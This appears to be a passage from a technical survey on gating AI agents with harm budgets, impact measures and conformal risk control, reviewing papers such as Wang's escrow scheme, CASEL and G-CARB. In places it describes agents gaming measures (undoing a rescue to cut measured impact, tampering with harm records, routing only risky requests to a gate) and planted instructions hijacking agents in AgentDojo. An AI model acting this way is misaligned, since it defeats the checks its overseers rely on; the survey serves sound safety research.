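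One proposed baseline is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If the true model of the person is in the set, the imitator never overstates the chance that the person would take an action. An AI that stays close to this imitator is then at least as close to the person, whether the limit is on average or maximum divergence. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody has found a practical way to compute one for a large language model.

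### Copyright and repeated prompts

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak used a similar minimum in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). They compare a model with a safe version that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. In the strict form of their definition, a model is k-near access-free for a prompt if, for every protected work, no output is more than 2^k times as likely as it would be from that work's safe version. If the safe version would reproduce a novel only by an astronomically unlikely coincidence, so would the real model.

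To build such a model, a developer can split the training data so that each work appears in only one half, and train a separate model on each half. The combined model gives each output the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they sum to one. At least one of the two models was trained without any given work, so before rescaling, the combined model can't be more likely than that safe model to produce any output. If the lower probabilities sum to one half, rescaling doubles them, and k is 1.

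In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), the computer scientist Aloni Cohen proved that near access-free models can still enable verbatim copying. For example, a user can copy a work through repeated prompts, because the definition limits the response to each prompt separately. A model might correctly answer "What is the i-th bit of this poem?" for every i, while the safe version would have to guess. The model is only twice as likely as the safe version to give each correct answer, so k is 1 for every prompt. A user could still recover a 1,000-character poem with 8,000 such questions.

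By basic composition, a limit of k bits per prompt allows up to nk bits over n prompts. A company could give each user a total budget, but ordinary questions would also use it up, and users could pool their answers.

Aloni Cohen instead proposes a standard based on what the user produces. It protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. Differentially private training meets this standard if the training data satisfies a strict rule against duplicated copyrighted material. The privacy guarantee covers the trained model, so by the post-processing rule, prompting it any number of times adds no privacy loss. Private training therefore suits repeated use better than a limit on each response.

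### Impact measures

A ratio limit compares behaviour, not its effects on the world. An AI might be much more likely than the baseline to write a semicolon, which would use up the budget without affecting anybody. Impact measures try to compare the effects directly, usually with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed from 2018 onwards, the designer picks a set of auxiliary goals. At each step, the agent receives a penalty for changing how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. Deleting the only copy of a file has a high penalty because it makes some goals unreachable. Obtaining an administrator's password does too, because it makes many goals easier. In small simulated worlds, agents trained this way behaved cautiously even when the auxiliary goals were randomly generated.

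An early version included an impact budget. The designer measures the penalty for a minor reference action, calls it one unit, and allows the agent N units. A plan that exceeds N units scores worse than doing nothing. The designer starts with a very small N and raises it until the agent does something useful.

The result depends on when the comparison with doing nothing begins. Suppose an agent's task is to stop a faulty program from erasing a customer's files. If the agent is compared with one that did nothing from the start, the files' survival counts as an impact. The agent could reduce its measured impact by saving the files, collecting its reward, and then erasing them. A step-by-step baseline prevents this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that point on, so erasing the files after saving them counts as a new impact.

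Step-by-step comparisons can also give a limit on the effects of the whole plan. Let U(t) be the value of some measured quantity at the end of the episode if the agent acts for t steps and then does nothing. Since the changes between one value and the next add up to the total change,

|U(n) − U(0)| ≤ |U(1) − U(0)| + |U(2) − U(1)| + … + |U(n) − U(n − 1)|.

A gate can charge each term to a ledger when the agent takes the corresponding step. Undoing an effect earns no credit, so an agent can't recover the budget it spent on a rescue by causing damage that reverses it. The drawback is that cleaning up after a mistake also uses some of the budget.

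Each comparison has to cover effects through the end of the episode. Suppose an agent opens a network port to download a file, and an intruder will use the port an hour later unless somebody closes it. The basic form of attainable utility preservation assumes that the agent would actively pursue each auxiliary goal after the current step. It could then close the port at once, so opening it appears to change little. If the comparison instead assumed that the agent does nothing more, it would include the break-in and count it against the step that opened the port.

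This calculation needs a good model of the world. Osogami considers existing impact measures practical only in relatively simple environments, because they require information about the state of the world that an agent in an open-ended setting can't observe. A ratio limit avoids that requirement because the world's responses cancel out of the ratio. But the operator has to know how often the baseline causes harm.

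## Charging each approved action against a harm budget

A gate that can estimate how dangerous each action is doesn't need a baseline, because it can charge an allowance for each approved action to a harm budget. The nearest counterpart of a privacy filter for actions is Progressive Risk Vesting, which Wang proposed in September 2026 for agents that create other agents. Its guarantee is as firm as a privacy filter's if every allowance really is an upper bound on the action's chance of causing serious harm, but finding such bounds is much harder than tracking how much of the budget has been used.

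### Sandboxed work and real authority

Suppose an agent has to repair a live online service. It creates helper agents to find the fault and draft patches, and the helpers create helpers of their own. Most of them work on a disposable copy of the code with no network access, where they can't cause the harm the operator wants to prevent. Wang's scheme charges nothing against the harm budget for this work, which uses only computing time.

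The charge occurs at activation, when an agent takes an action in the real world or receives a permission that makes harm possible. Deploying a patch and getting access to a password are both activations. A banking agent can draft a transfer inside the sandbox, but sending it is an activation. If the operator considers reading private data a harm in itself, reading it is also an activation.

The whole episode has one budget, which Wang calls an escrow. For each request, the gate calculates an allowance, checks the remaining budget, and then deducts the allowance and authorises the action in one indivisible step. The gate deducts nothing for a refused request. A retry after an action has taken effect needs a new allowance, because the second attempt can do further harm. A permission that lasts an hour needs an allowance that covers everything the agent might do with it in that hour. A request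 that a human approves still goes back through the gate and needs an allowance like any other.

Charging for a helper when the agent activates it leaves more room for exploration than charging when the agent creates it. In one of Wang's simulations, an agent generates candidate solutions and activates the one with the best score, which is a noisy measure of quality. The budget is 5% and each charge is 1%. If the agent is charged for every candidate it creates, the budget covers only five. If it is charged only for the candidate it activates, the best number to generate is 14, and the average result is about 6% better after subtracting a small penalty for the computing each candidate uses. The simulation's numbers are invented, but the advantage is general, because any plan that fits the budget with charges at creation also fits with charges at activation.

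### Why the total stays within the budget

Let Hᵢ be the event that the i-th activation causes serious harm, and let aᵢ be its allowance. The gate must set aᵢ before the action takes effect, and the allowance must satisfy

Pr(Hᵢ | everything before activation i) ≤ aᵢ.

The gate also keeps the sum of the allowances within the budget B in every possible episode. The proof then takes three lines:

Pr(any harm) ≤ Pr(H₁) + Pr(H₂) + …

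= E[ Pr(H₁ | history) + Pr(H₂ | history) + … ]

≤ E[ a₁ + a₂ + … ] ≤ B.

The first line is the union bound. The second holds because an event's probability is the average of its conditional probabilities over all possible prior histories. The third replaces each conditional probability with its allowance and uses the limit on the allowances' sum.

The proof uses a union bound, so the harms don't need to be independent. The number of activations doesn't need to be fixed either, because the allowances sum to at most B in every episode. The agents can therefore decide as they go how many helpers to create, which requests to make and when to stop.

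Dependence affects how large the allowances must be. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that all the agents share a flaw that makes every activation harmful. The first allowance must then be at least one in 1,000. If the first activation is harmless, that rules out the flaw, and the gate can charge much less for the next one. But if the harm would take a month to show, the flaw can't be ruled out before the next activation, and the gate has to charge one in 1,000 again.

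### When a correct average is the wrong allowance

An allowance must account for the agent's choice to make this particular request. In Wang's example, half of all possible requests are harmless and the other half each cause harm with probability 2r. A gate that charges r for every request is right on average. But if the agent can tell the two halves apart and submits only the risky requests, each charge is half what it should be. With r at 0.1% and a budget of 1%, the gate approves ten requests, and their combined chance of harm is almost 2%.

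A coding agent with no malicious intent might finish easy repairs in the sandbox and ask for access to the live system only for hard ones, which are more likely to go wrong. Several layers of agents can make the error worse. Suppose one request in eight has a probability 8r of causing harm and the rest have none, and each of three layers passes on only the riskier half of the requests it receives. The average risk over all requests is r, but every request that reaches the gate has a risk of 8r.

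An epsilon can't fail in this way, because it holds whatever led the analyst to choose the mechanism.

Averages can hide risk within a single action too. When an agent sends an email, text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body but should never determine the recipient. Suppose a call to an email tool has ten fields, and the agent gets the recipient wrong 5% of the time but never makes a mistake in the other nine. The average error rate per field is only 0.5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each type of field its own threshold and risk budget, except for the rarest types, which it pools because they have too few examples.

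A gate could similarly estimate risk from the requests that agents submit, instead of from all the requests they might make. But agents may submit different requests when the operator installs a new model, or when an attacker finds a kind of request whose risk the gate underestimates.

### When authority multiplies

An agent with real authority may pass it on to several helpers, which may pass it on in turn. Wang models this as a branching process in which each authorised agent independently causes harm with a small probability p and authorises an average of R helpers. The number of helpers follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events.

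Let x be the chance of harm anywhere in the tree of authorised agents. The tree is harmless only if the first agent does no harm and every helper's own tree is harmless too, which gives

1 − x = (1 − p) × e^(−Rx).

For small x, this is approximately x = p + Rx − R²x²/2. If R is below 1, the squared term is negligible and x is about p/(1 − R). If R is exactly 1, the x on the left cancels with Rx on the right, so x is about √(2p). If R is above 1, there is a positive chance that the tree never stops growing, and a tree with infinitely many agents is certain to cause harm eventually.

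| Average number of authorised helpers | Total risk if p is 1 in 10,000 | Total risk if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% |

Making each agent 100 times safer reduces the total risk by a factor of 100 in the first row and 10 in the second. It makes almost no difference in the third row, because 58% is the chance that the tree grows forever.

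Only authorised helpers count towards R. If each authorised agent creates three sandboxed helpers on average, and the gate authorises fewer than a third of them, R stays below 1. Operators can therefore let many helpers search, as long as the gate authorises few of them to act.

Real trees are finite, and their failures may not be independent, so the model is a rough guide. Wang's ledger works for any value of R because it limits the number of activations. With a budget of 1% and an allowance of one in 10,000 per activation, the gate stops after 100 activations. If R is 0.5, an episode has two authorised agents on average and will hardly ever reach that limit. If R is 1.5, about 58% of episodes will reach it, and the gate will halt them before their work is finished.

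### Where the allowances come from

A gate has to infer its bounds on harm from evidence, because it can't guarantee them by adding noise as a privacy curator can. Direct testing is too slow to establish these bounds for rare harms.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose estimating harm with a cautious theory of the world. The gate starts with a list of theories, each of which predicts both ordinary observations and harm. It gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so theories that predict the data well gain weight. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives. Averaging the theories' predictions can dangerously understate the risk, because the correct theory may predict disaster but have little weight.

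Bengio and colleagues decide which theories are plausible by using the fact that the true theory is unlikely to lose most of its weight. Let w be the true theory's prior weight. If that theory generates the data, the expected value of the reciprocal of its weight can't rise over time, so the reciprocal is a supermartingale, like the process in the proof of the Rényi filter. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below δw.

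The gate ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in this set at every step. The highest probability of harm in the set is then a valid allowance.

This bound suits a ledger because it holds for every possible action at every step simultaneously, so an agent can't invalidate it by studying the gate before picking its actions. The operator also has to allow for the failure probability δ only once, so the chance of any harm in the episode is at most B + δ. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a similar budget theorem for charges that, with high probability, are all valid at once. Chen warns that ordinary conformal calibration, a way to set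 limits from past errors, generally fails to provide such charges when the agent's choices depend on those charges.

If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the gate can use a simpler rule and pick the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted probability of harm. The true theory eventually has more weight than any other, and from then on the chosen theory's prediction will be at least as high as the true probability. But nobody knows when that point is reached, and an agent's own actions keep changing the data it sees.

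Both versions assume that the true theory is on the list. They also assume that the gate can calculate the weights exactly, which is infeasible for any realistic list of theories about the world. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the weights, but then the agent might find loopholes in the network. The theorem also doesn't limit excessive caution. A simple theory that fits all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions, and the gate would have to block them. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a risk budget among a system's data, hardware and model, and its guarantee also depends on calibrated estimates of risk.

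While the records are accurate, the data fit the theories "harm happened" and "harm was recorded" equally well. If the agent tampers with the records, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. A small enough α will very probably keep both theories in the set until the first tampering. If the true theory counts tampering as a harm, the gate may be able to block the tampering in advance.

### The exploding bandit

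Bengio and colleagues tested their gate on a game in which an agent chooses among a machine's ten levers for up to 25 turns. Each lever gives a random reward whose average depends on the lever's known features and a hidden list of ten bits. The 1,024 possible lists are the theories, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. The gate blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit.

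Even a gate that used the true risks didn't keep the agent safe when the limit was 10% per turn. If every turn carried a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%. A ledger with a total budget of 10% would allow only one such turn.

With a small α, the cautious gate blocked almost everything, so the agent had few explosions and earned little reward. With α near 1, the gate blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a gate that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes slightly better or slightly worse.

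The most worrying result is that, when α was large, the gate usually underestimated the risk of levers with a true explosion risk of 50%. Across all levers, its estimates were still above the true risk much more often than the theorem required, mainly because it overestimated the risk of safer levers. An operator who checked only how often the estimates were high enough would miss these failures, and a reward-seeking agent would be drawn to the 50% levers.

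This is consistent with the theorem. With 1,024 equally likely theories, α has to be below about 0.00005 for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, and above about 0.001 the theorem gives no guarantee. But the agent earned a useful reward only when α was too large for a meaningful guarantee, even though the game had so few theories and one of them was certain to be true.

### Harms that take more than one action

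Suppose an agent copies customer records into a private folder and later makes the folder public to share a price list. Neither action usually does harm, but together they expose the records. The proof still covers this harm if the gate includes it in some action's allowance.

When the agent copies the records, the allowance must include the chance that somebody else will expose the folder. When the agent asks to make the folder public, the chance of harm given the history is close to 100%, so the gate must refuse. If the agent had made the folder public first, copying the records would be the dangerous action. In either order, the later action's allowance must include the risk it adds to the situation the earlier one created.

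A fixed penalty for each type of action can't account for how earlier actions change its risk. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) gives tools a penalty of 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high risk, and leaves tools that are dangerous only in combination to future work. Checking every combination isn't practical either, since 1,000 past actions already form almost 500,000 pairs. The gate instead needs an accurate record of the state that earlier actions have left, such as what each folder contains and who can open it.

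Chen offers a way to charge for combined actions when their risk depends on a running total. The gate calculates the risk of the total before and after each action and charges the difference. Suppose an agent pays a supplier in advance, and the risk is 1% for $100,000 and grows with the square of the amount outstanding. If the gate assessed ten payments of $10,000 separately, it would charge 0.01% for each, or 0.1% in total. Under Chen's rule, it charges 0.01% for the first, 0.03% for the second, and so on up to 0.19% for the tenth. These charges add up to 1%, the same as for a single $100,000 payment, so splitting the payment doesn't reduce the total charge.

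The rule works only if the gate tracks every payment that contributes to the risk. An agent could avoid the higher charges by paying through a second company or a new account that the gate doesn't connect with the first.

### A budget that increased harm

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which adding a budget made agents more harmful. CASEL scores each proposed action by multiplying its estimated chance of failure by the failure's severity, rated from 0 to 1. It then carries the action out directly, verifies it, tries it in a sandbox or sends it to a human for approval, choosing the option with the lowest sum of remaining expected harm and cost.

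An optional ledger adds up the scores of the actions that CASEL carries out directly. If the next action would push the total over the budget, it has to go through a check instead. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected harm from directly executed actions stays within the budget if each action's score is at least its expected harm given the history. The proof averages over histories as Wang's does. The theorem limits expected harm but not the chance of a serious incident, and it doesn't cover failures that get past the checks.

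The simulation used 6,000 episodes of 20 actions for each of 20 random seeds. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification lets through 42% of failures, a sandbox test 15% and human approval 4%. They adjusted the methods in the table so that they all used the same amount of computing. An episode counted as harmful if any action failed with a consequence of 0.45 or more.

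| Method | Harmful episodes | Average harm per episode | Actions sent to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the actions most likely to fail | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Check the actions with the highest scores | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| CASEL with a budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

The budget made things worse by directing checks to the wrong actions. Once it was used up, even low-risk actions late in the episode had to be checked. Verifying an action with an expected harm of 0.001 prevents about 0.0006 of harm, while verifying one with an expected harm of 0.05 takes the same amount of computing and prevents 0.029. To keep total computing equal, the version with the budget had to run fewer ordinary checks, and it sent only half as many actions to a human as the version without it.

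The scores weren't valid allowances either. They were calibrated estimates, which are right on average and therefore often too low, and the true expected harm exceeded the score on 54% of directly executed actions. Even so, the total harm from those actions was only about 2% over the budget of 0.08. Checked actions, which the ledger didn't charge for, added another 0.086, about half the total harm.

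This result counts against one way of spending a budget, not against budgets in general. CASEL's ledger never blocks an action or ends an episode, so it isn't a filter. It selects which actions to check on a first-come, first-served basis. An operator who can run only a limited number of checks should use them where they prevent the most harm, regardless of how much of the budget earlier actions have used.

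Wang's analysis suggests a better way to ration risk. When an operator maximises the value of a job under a limit on total expected charges, the agent should take a risk only if the added value per unit of risk meets a fixed threshold. The threshold stays the same throughout the job, so a harmless action is as easy to justify at step 19 as at step 2. CASEL without the ledger already follows a similar rule, because it weighs harm against the burden of checks in the same way at every step. An operator could use a fixed threshold to guide decisions and keep the budget as a hard limit that a typical episode never reaches. CASEL's simulation didn't test this combination.

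### Budgets that refuse actions

Two other experiments used ledgers that can block an action. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give an agent a budget of 20 points for a whole task. Before each step, their gate samples 200 possible outcomes, scores the risk of each, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If the result exceeds the remaining points, the agent must try something else, and after repeated failures the task ends with a safe default reply.

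In tests with malicious instructions in the user's request, this lowered the average success rate of attacks on four language models from 77% to 45%. But the points aren't probabilities, so the budget doesn't bound the chance of harm. The experiment also doesn't show that sharing the budget across steps helped. For Llama 3 70B, removing the budget check returned the attack success rate to 87.75%, exactly the same as for an undefended agent, which suggests that removing the check removed the whole gate. A fairer comparison would keep the gate and give each step its own fixed limit.

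In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) isolates the effect of sharing a budget. The simulation has 50 purchasing agents working for one company, which will accept up to $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. Each agent can spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and there is a limit on how often it can buy. A sudden price rise then prompts all the agents to buy at once. With only the individual limits in place, total losses exceeded $250,000 in all 300 runs and averaged 2.4 times that amount. With 1,000 agents, losses averaged 48 times the company's limit.

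A shared ledger charged each purchase 52% of its value, enough to cover the loss 95% of the time, and refused purchases that would exceed the budget. Losses then stayed within the limit in every run and averaged about half of it. But only 14% of the purchases in the rush went through, and later ones had to wait for the budget to refill.

The protection depended on accurate charges. When charges were half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit, and nothing in the ledger showed it. Charges four times the correct amount were easier to notice, because the agents could then make only 5%, by value, of the purchases they proposed.

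Charges that were correct for ordinary days also failed when the price rise made losses harder to recover. The company normally recovered 75% of a purchase's value, but in this version it recovered only 25% during the rush. Each purchase then lost about 75% of its value on average, while the ledger still charged 52%, and 59% of runs exceeded the limit. Raising the charges after the rush began helped only if the gate reacted almost immediately. When it took a tenth of the rush to react, 39% of runs still exceeded the limit.

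Allowances based on the whole history would have risen as soon as the rush began, but the gate would have had to detect the rush from the first few purchases. Such rushes are plausible for real agents. In records from AgentDojo, a public test of agents' resistance to malicious instructions, Mohammadi found that, on average, a single planted instruction led 84% of the agents that encountered it to take the same external action, even though they were working on different tasks.

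## Bounding harm over a whole episode instead of action by action

An operator can avoid estimating the risk of each action by measuring how often whole episodes include harm. The operator runs an agent many times in a test environment, works out which episodes a given gate would have stopped in time, and picks the loosest gate that would have kept harm acceptably rare. The operator doesn't have to add up risks across actions, because the outcome of each episode already reflects the combined effect of its actions. But this method requires many test episodes, and the results apply only to future episodes that resemble them.

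### Conformal risk control

Suppose a scoring rule gives every action the agent proposes a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate ends the episode before the first action that scores above a threshold λ and hands the task to a human. A lower λ prevents more harm but interrupts more work, so the operator wants the highest λ that keeps the share of harmful episodes within a budget α.

The obvious method is to replay n logged episodes at each λ and choose the highest one that meets the budget. This is slightly too optimistic, because it favours a λ that happens to do well on these particular episodes. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, corrects for this by adding one imaginary harmful episode to the count. Let Lᵢ(λ) be 1 if episode i includes harm before the gate stops it, and 0 otherwise. The operator picks the largest λ for which

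(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 492 logged episodes and a budget of 5%, the gate may let harm through in at most 23 of them.

The proof assumes that the n logged episodes and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the same episodes is equally likely. Let λ* be the largest threshold at which at most α(n + 1) of these n + 1 episodes would be harmful. Finding λ* requires knowing how the next episode would go at every threshold. The operator doesn't know this and counts the next episode as harmful, so the operator's λ can't be higher than λ*.

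We can leave out each of the n + 1 episodes in turn, treating it as the unknown one. The resulting threshold is never higher than λ*, and lowering the threshold never adds harm, so the total harm across the left-out episodes is at most α(n + 1), an average of at most α per episode. The real next episode is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of harm is also at most α.

The guarantee holds however the actions within an episode depend on each other. It also holds if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the operator fixes the scoring rule beforehand, though a poor rule makes the gate less useful.

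### A record of harm that has happened

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, apply this method to AI agents and call it CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget). Their "harm ledger" lists harms that occurred in the logged episodes rather than allowances, and the operator uses it only to choose λ. Harm stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs it. Otherwise, a looser gate could appear to reduce harm by giving the agent time to repair it, and the proof would fail.

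A harm ledger can include harm from combinations of actions. If an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and emails the note to an outsider, the ledger records a leak, even if each action looked acceptable. The logs also reflect how the agent tends to choose its requests, so an allowance based on average requests can be too low.

The operator must count harmful episodes, not the share of harmful actions. Suppose every episode has 20 actions, and in 40% of episodes only the last action is harmful, while the rest have no harmful actions. The harmful-action rate is then at most 5% in every episode, so a gate calibrated to keep that rate within 5% can let every episode run to the end.

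Yu and colleagues found this problem in AgentDojo, the public test of agents' resistance to planted instructions. They logged 984 episodes without a gate for each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They then randomly split each model's episodes into 492 for choosing λ and 492 for testing it, and repeated this 200 times. The table shows the average results. Its CARB gate scored each action using the proposal and a random part of the history.

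| Model and budget | Harmful episodes, no gate | Harmful episodes, limit on action rate | Harmful episodes, CARB | Episodes CARB stopped | Tasks finished under CARB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 5% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 10% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3, 5% | 22.5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3, 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |

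At three of the four settings, the gate that limited the rate of harmful actions left as many harmful episodes as having no gate. The rate stayed between 2.7% and 4.4%, within every budget. The comparison is imperfect because the rate-limiting gate also scored each action without seeing any history.

CARB kept average harm within the budget, but Qwen2.5 finished only 16.8% of its tasks under the 5% budget, compared with 43.6% without a gate. Qwen3 could do almost nothing under the same budget. A gate becomes this restrictive when its scores don't separate harmful episodes from harmless ones. If the evidence looked identical in both, cutting harm from 22.5% to 5% would require stopping at least 78% of the harmless episodes as well.

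G-CARB is designed to improve the evidence given to the scoring rule. It links records that share an identifier or a piece of text, then passes on only those on a path from private data to the proposed action. This roughly halved the number of records at the budgets in the table. For Qwen2.5 at 5%, it raised the share of finished tasks by about ten percentage points compared with using the whole history, but a random selection of the same size did about as well. The scoring rule adds risk for any private or suspicious record in its input, related or not, so removing records at random also prevents needless stops.

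The links did matter in episodes that Yu and colleagues built for the purpose, with 80 leaks and 240 harmless near-misses. Every version of the gate stopped all the leaks. G-CARB stopped none of the harmless episodes, the gate with the full history stopped a third, and the gate with random records stopped two thirds.

The guarantee covers only harm that the ledger records. This ledger detects private data by searching for exact marker strings, so it could miss a paraphrased leak, and nobody has independently checked its labels.

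### What a log can settle

Replay assumes the agent would have behaved the same way until the gate acted. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested when replay works, mostly with agents in a command-line sandbox. For a gate that ends the episode, the log was enough to estimate harm. Replay predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, and harm occurred in 3.0% of live runs.

A gate that refuses an action and lets the agent try again is harder to assess, because a log made without a gate doesn't show what the agent does after a refusal. From 7,200 logged episodes, Zhao and colleagues could conclude only that, with one such gate, between 10% and 45% of episodes would still involve harm. They had saved the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring step, so they could restart the 2,929 episodes that the gate would have interrupted. The restarts narrowed the estimate to 15.8%, compared with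 16.5% in live runs.

The log also has to record when harm happened. In one log of 1,000 episodes, 39 had harm before a stopping gate would have acted, which certifies with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5.1%. If the log had recorded only whether each episode included harm, Zhao and colleagues would have had to count 94 episodes as harmful, and the certified limit would have been 11.1%.

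As with the agent's supplier orders, ruling out even a one in 1,000 risk takes thousands of clean episodes. The formula for conformal risk control adds one imaginary harmful episode to the n logged ones, so no threshold can satisfy a budget below 1/(n + 1). A budget of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 logged episodes, and with exactly that many, the gate can't let harm through in any of them. Whole-episode calibration is therefore practical for fairly common harms, such as misdirected emails, but not for a disaster whose risk must stay below one in a million.

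Logs can also go out of date quickly, so an operator who tells the agent about the gate or replaces the model needs new evidence. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about the gate, the gate stopped 181 of 400 episodes, seven percentage points more than when they didn't tell it. When they replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged episodes.

### When people have tested only the parts

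Some systems have stages that an operator can't recalibrate together, for example because they come from different vendors. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies a system in which a language model classifies network traffic by type of attack and then identifies the variant. Each stage outputs a set of possible labels, with at most a 5% chance of omitting the true one. The union bound therefore limits the chance that at least one stage omits the true label to 10%.

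If both stages tend to fail on the same traffic, the true chance that at least one fails is lower than the union bound, which counts a double failure twice. With two stages, that chance is exactly p₁ + p₂ − q, where q is the probability that both fail. With three or more stages, knowing how often each pair fails together isn't enough to calculate it.

Li gives an example in which each of three stages fails in 50% of episodes and each pair fails together in 27%. Two different systems fit these figures. In the first, no stage fails in 27% of episodes, exactly two fail in 69% and all three fail in 4%. In the second, no stage fails in 4% of episodes, exactly one fails in 69% and all three fail in 27%. At least one stage therefore fails in 73% of episodes in the first system and 96% in the second. Subtracting all three pairwise overlaps from the sum of the failure rates gives 69%, which is too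 low for both. A safe upper bound subtracts only enough overlaps to connect the stages without a loop, which here means two and gives 96%.

Measuring the overlap brought only small gains in practice. Li tested six open models on two datasets, with 3,500 test samples from one and 1,376 from the other. Directly counting the samples on which either stage failed lowered the average certified limit from 10% to 8.6%. Auditing each stage and the overlap separately, then combining the results, gave 9.9%. With smaller samples of 397 and 109, even the direct count gave a limit of 12.4%, worse than the union bound. Detecting rare overlaps, like detecting rare harms, can take thousands of samples.

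Li also ran the first stage on traffic from the dataset that hadn't been used to calibrate it. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the label set left out the true label for all 2,000 samples, even though two of the models still ranked the true label first more than 77% of the time. The models were almost certain about familiar traffic, so calibration set a very high probability threshold for including a label. One model's threshold was 98.8%, but on the unfamiliar traffic it never gave the true label a probability above 86.6%. An operator could at least have noticed the problem, because almost all the label sets were empty.

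The union bound can also help an operator choose which agents to use. Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, start from a map of all the ways to combine agents for a task, such as the routes a drone could take with a different agent flying each leg. For each route, they want the smallest loss that no agent on it will exceed, except with probability α. Their algorithm finds a good route and a good division of α among its agents together, without checking every route separately. On one route with eight agents and an α of 10%, the agents' shares ranged from zero to 2.3%.

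In simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the algorithm found the same routes as an exhaustive search. Its risk estimates were accurate to within a couple of percentage points, but the proven guarantee is much weaker. With 10,000 samples, 100 possible budget levels and a single route of eight agents, the theorem allows for a sampling error of about 26 percentage points at 95% confidence, on top of the 10% budget.

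The proof that the algorithm's choice is close to the best one also assumes that the agents' losses are independent. Agents that share a workspace can violate this assumption. When Zhao and colleagues had two agents work on a task in turn, both broke the rules in 8.5% of runs, compared with the 2% their separate rates would predict under independence. The union bound is still valid, but it overstates the risk by more than it would if the losses were independent. The method also needs a complete map in advance, and an agent that plans as it goes doesn't have one.

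### A guarantee that holds at every moment

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a hospital that updates its medical question-answering model every week. Under its contract, an automatic checker may flag at most 5% of the answers the hospital releases, and the hospital must meet this limit continuously. The weekly updates break exchangeability, and a guarantee that holds only on average doesn't satisfy the contract.

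Their method gives each candidate threshold a gambler who bets that the threshold is safe. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake b before each answer. If the threshold would release the answer, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.05b when the checker passes it and by 1 − 0.95b when the checker flags it. As long as the chance of a flag, given everything that has happened, is at least 5%, the wealth isn't expected to grow. It is then a supermartingale, like the process behind the Rényi filter, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

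The hospital can therefore accept a threshold as soon as its gambler reaches that level, no matter how often the hospital checks. With a δ of 5% and a constant stake of 0.5, reaching it takes 122 passed answers in a row, and each flagged answer undoes the gain from about 26 passed ones. If there are several candidate thresholds, δ has to cover all of them, so each gambler has to reach a higher level. The system uses the loosest accepted threshold and releases nothing until it has one.

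Khosravi and Huo prove that, with high probability, the flagged share never exceeds 5% plus a margin. The margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of released answers, and there is a further term for drift. The theorem doesn't specify its constants. If the main one is 1 and δ is 5%, the main part of the margin is about 22 percentage points after 100 answers and 2.3 after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest at the start, although early clusters of failures are one of the problems Khosravi and Huo want to prevent.

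In experiments, the method did better than the theorem promises. The flagged share never exceeded the limit in 480 replays of question-answering tests, or in 100 runs based on five experiments in which a model kept training between rounds. Khosravi and Huo also tested question orders designed to cause trouble. Their method had no violations in 160 of these runs, while ordinary conformal risk control had 36. But in nine of the 16 test conditions, their method released no answers, even though the paper's abstract describes it as never refusing in this way.

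The method is hard to transfer to actions. Each gambler needs the checker's verdict on every answer its threshold would have released, including answers the system withheld. A checker can read a withheld answer, but nobody can observe the harm a blocked action would have done. The method also limits the rate of flagged answers rather than their total, so at a 5% limit, a hospital that releases 10,000 answers may release 500 flagged ones.

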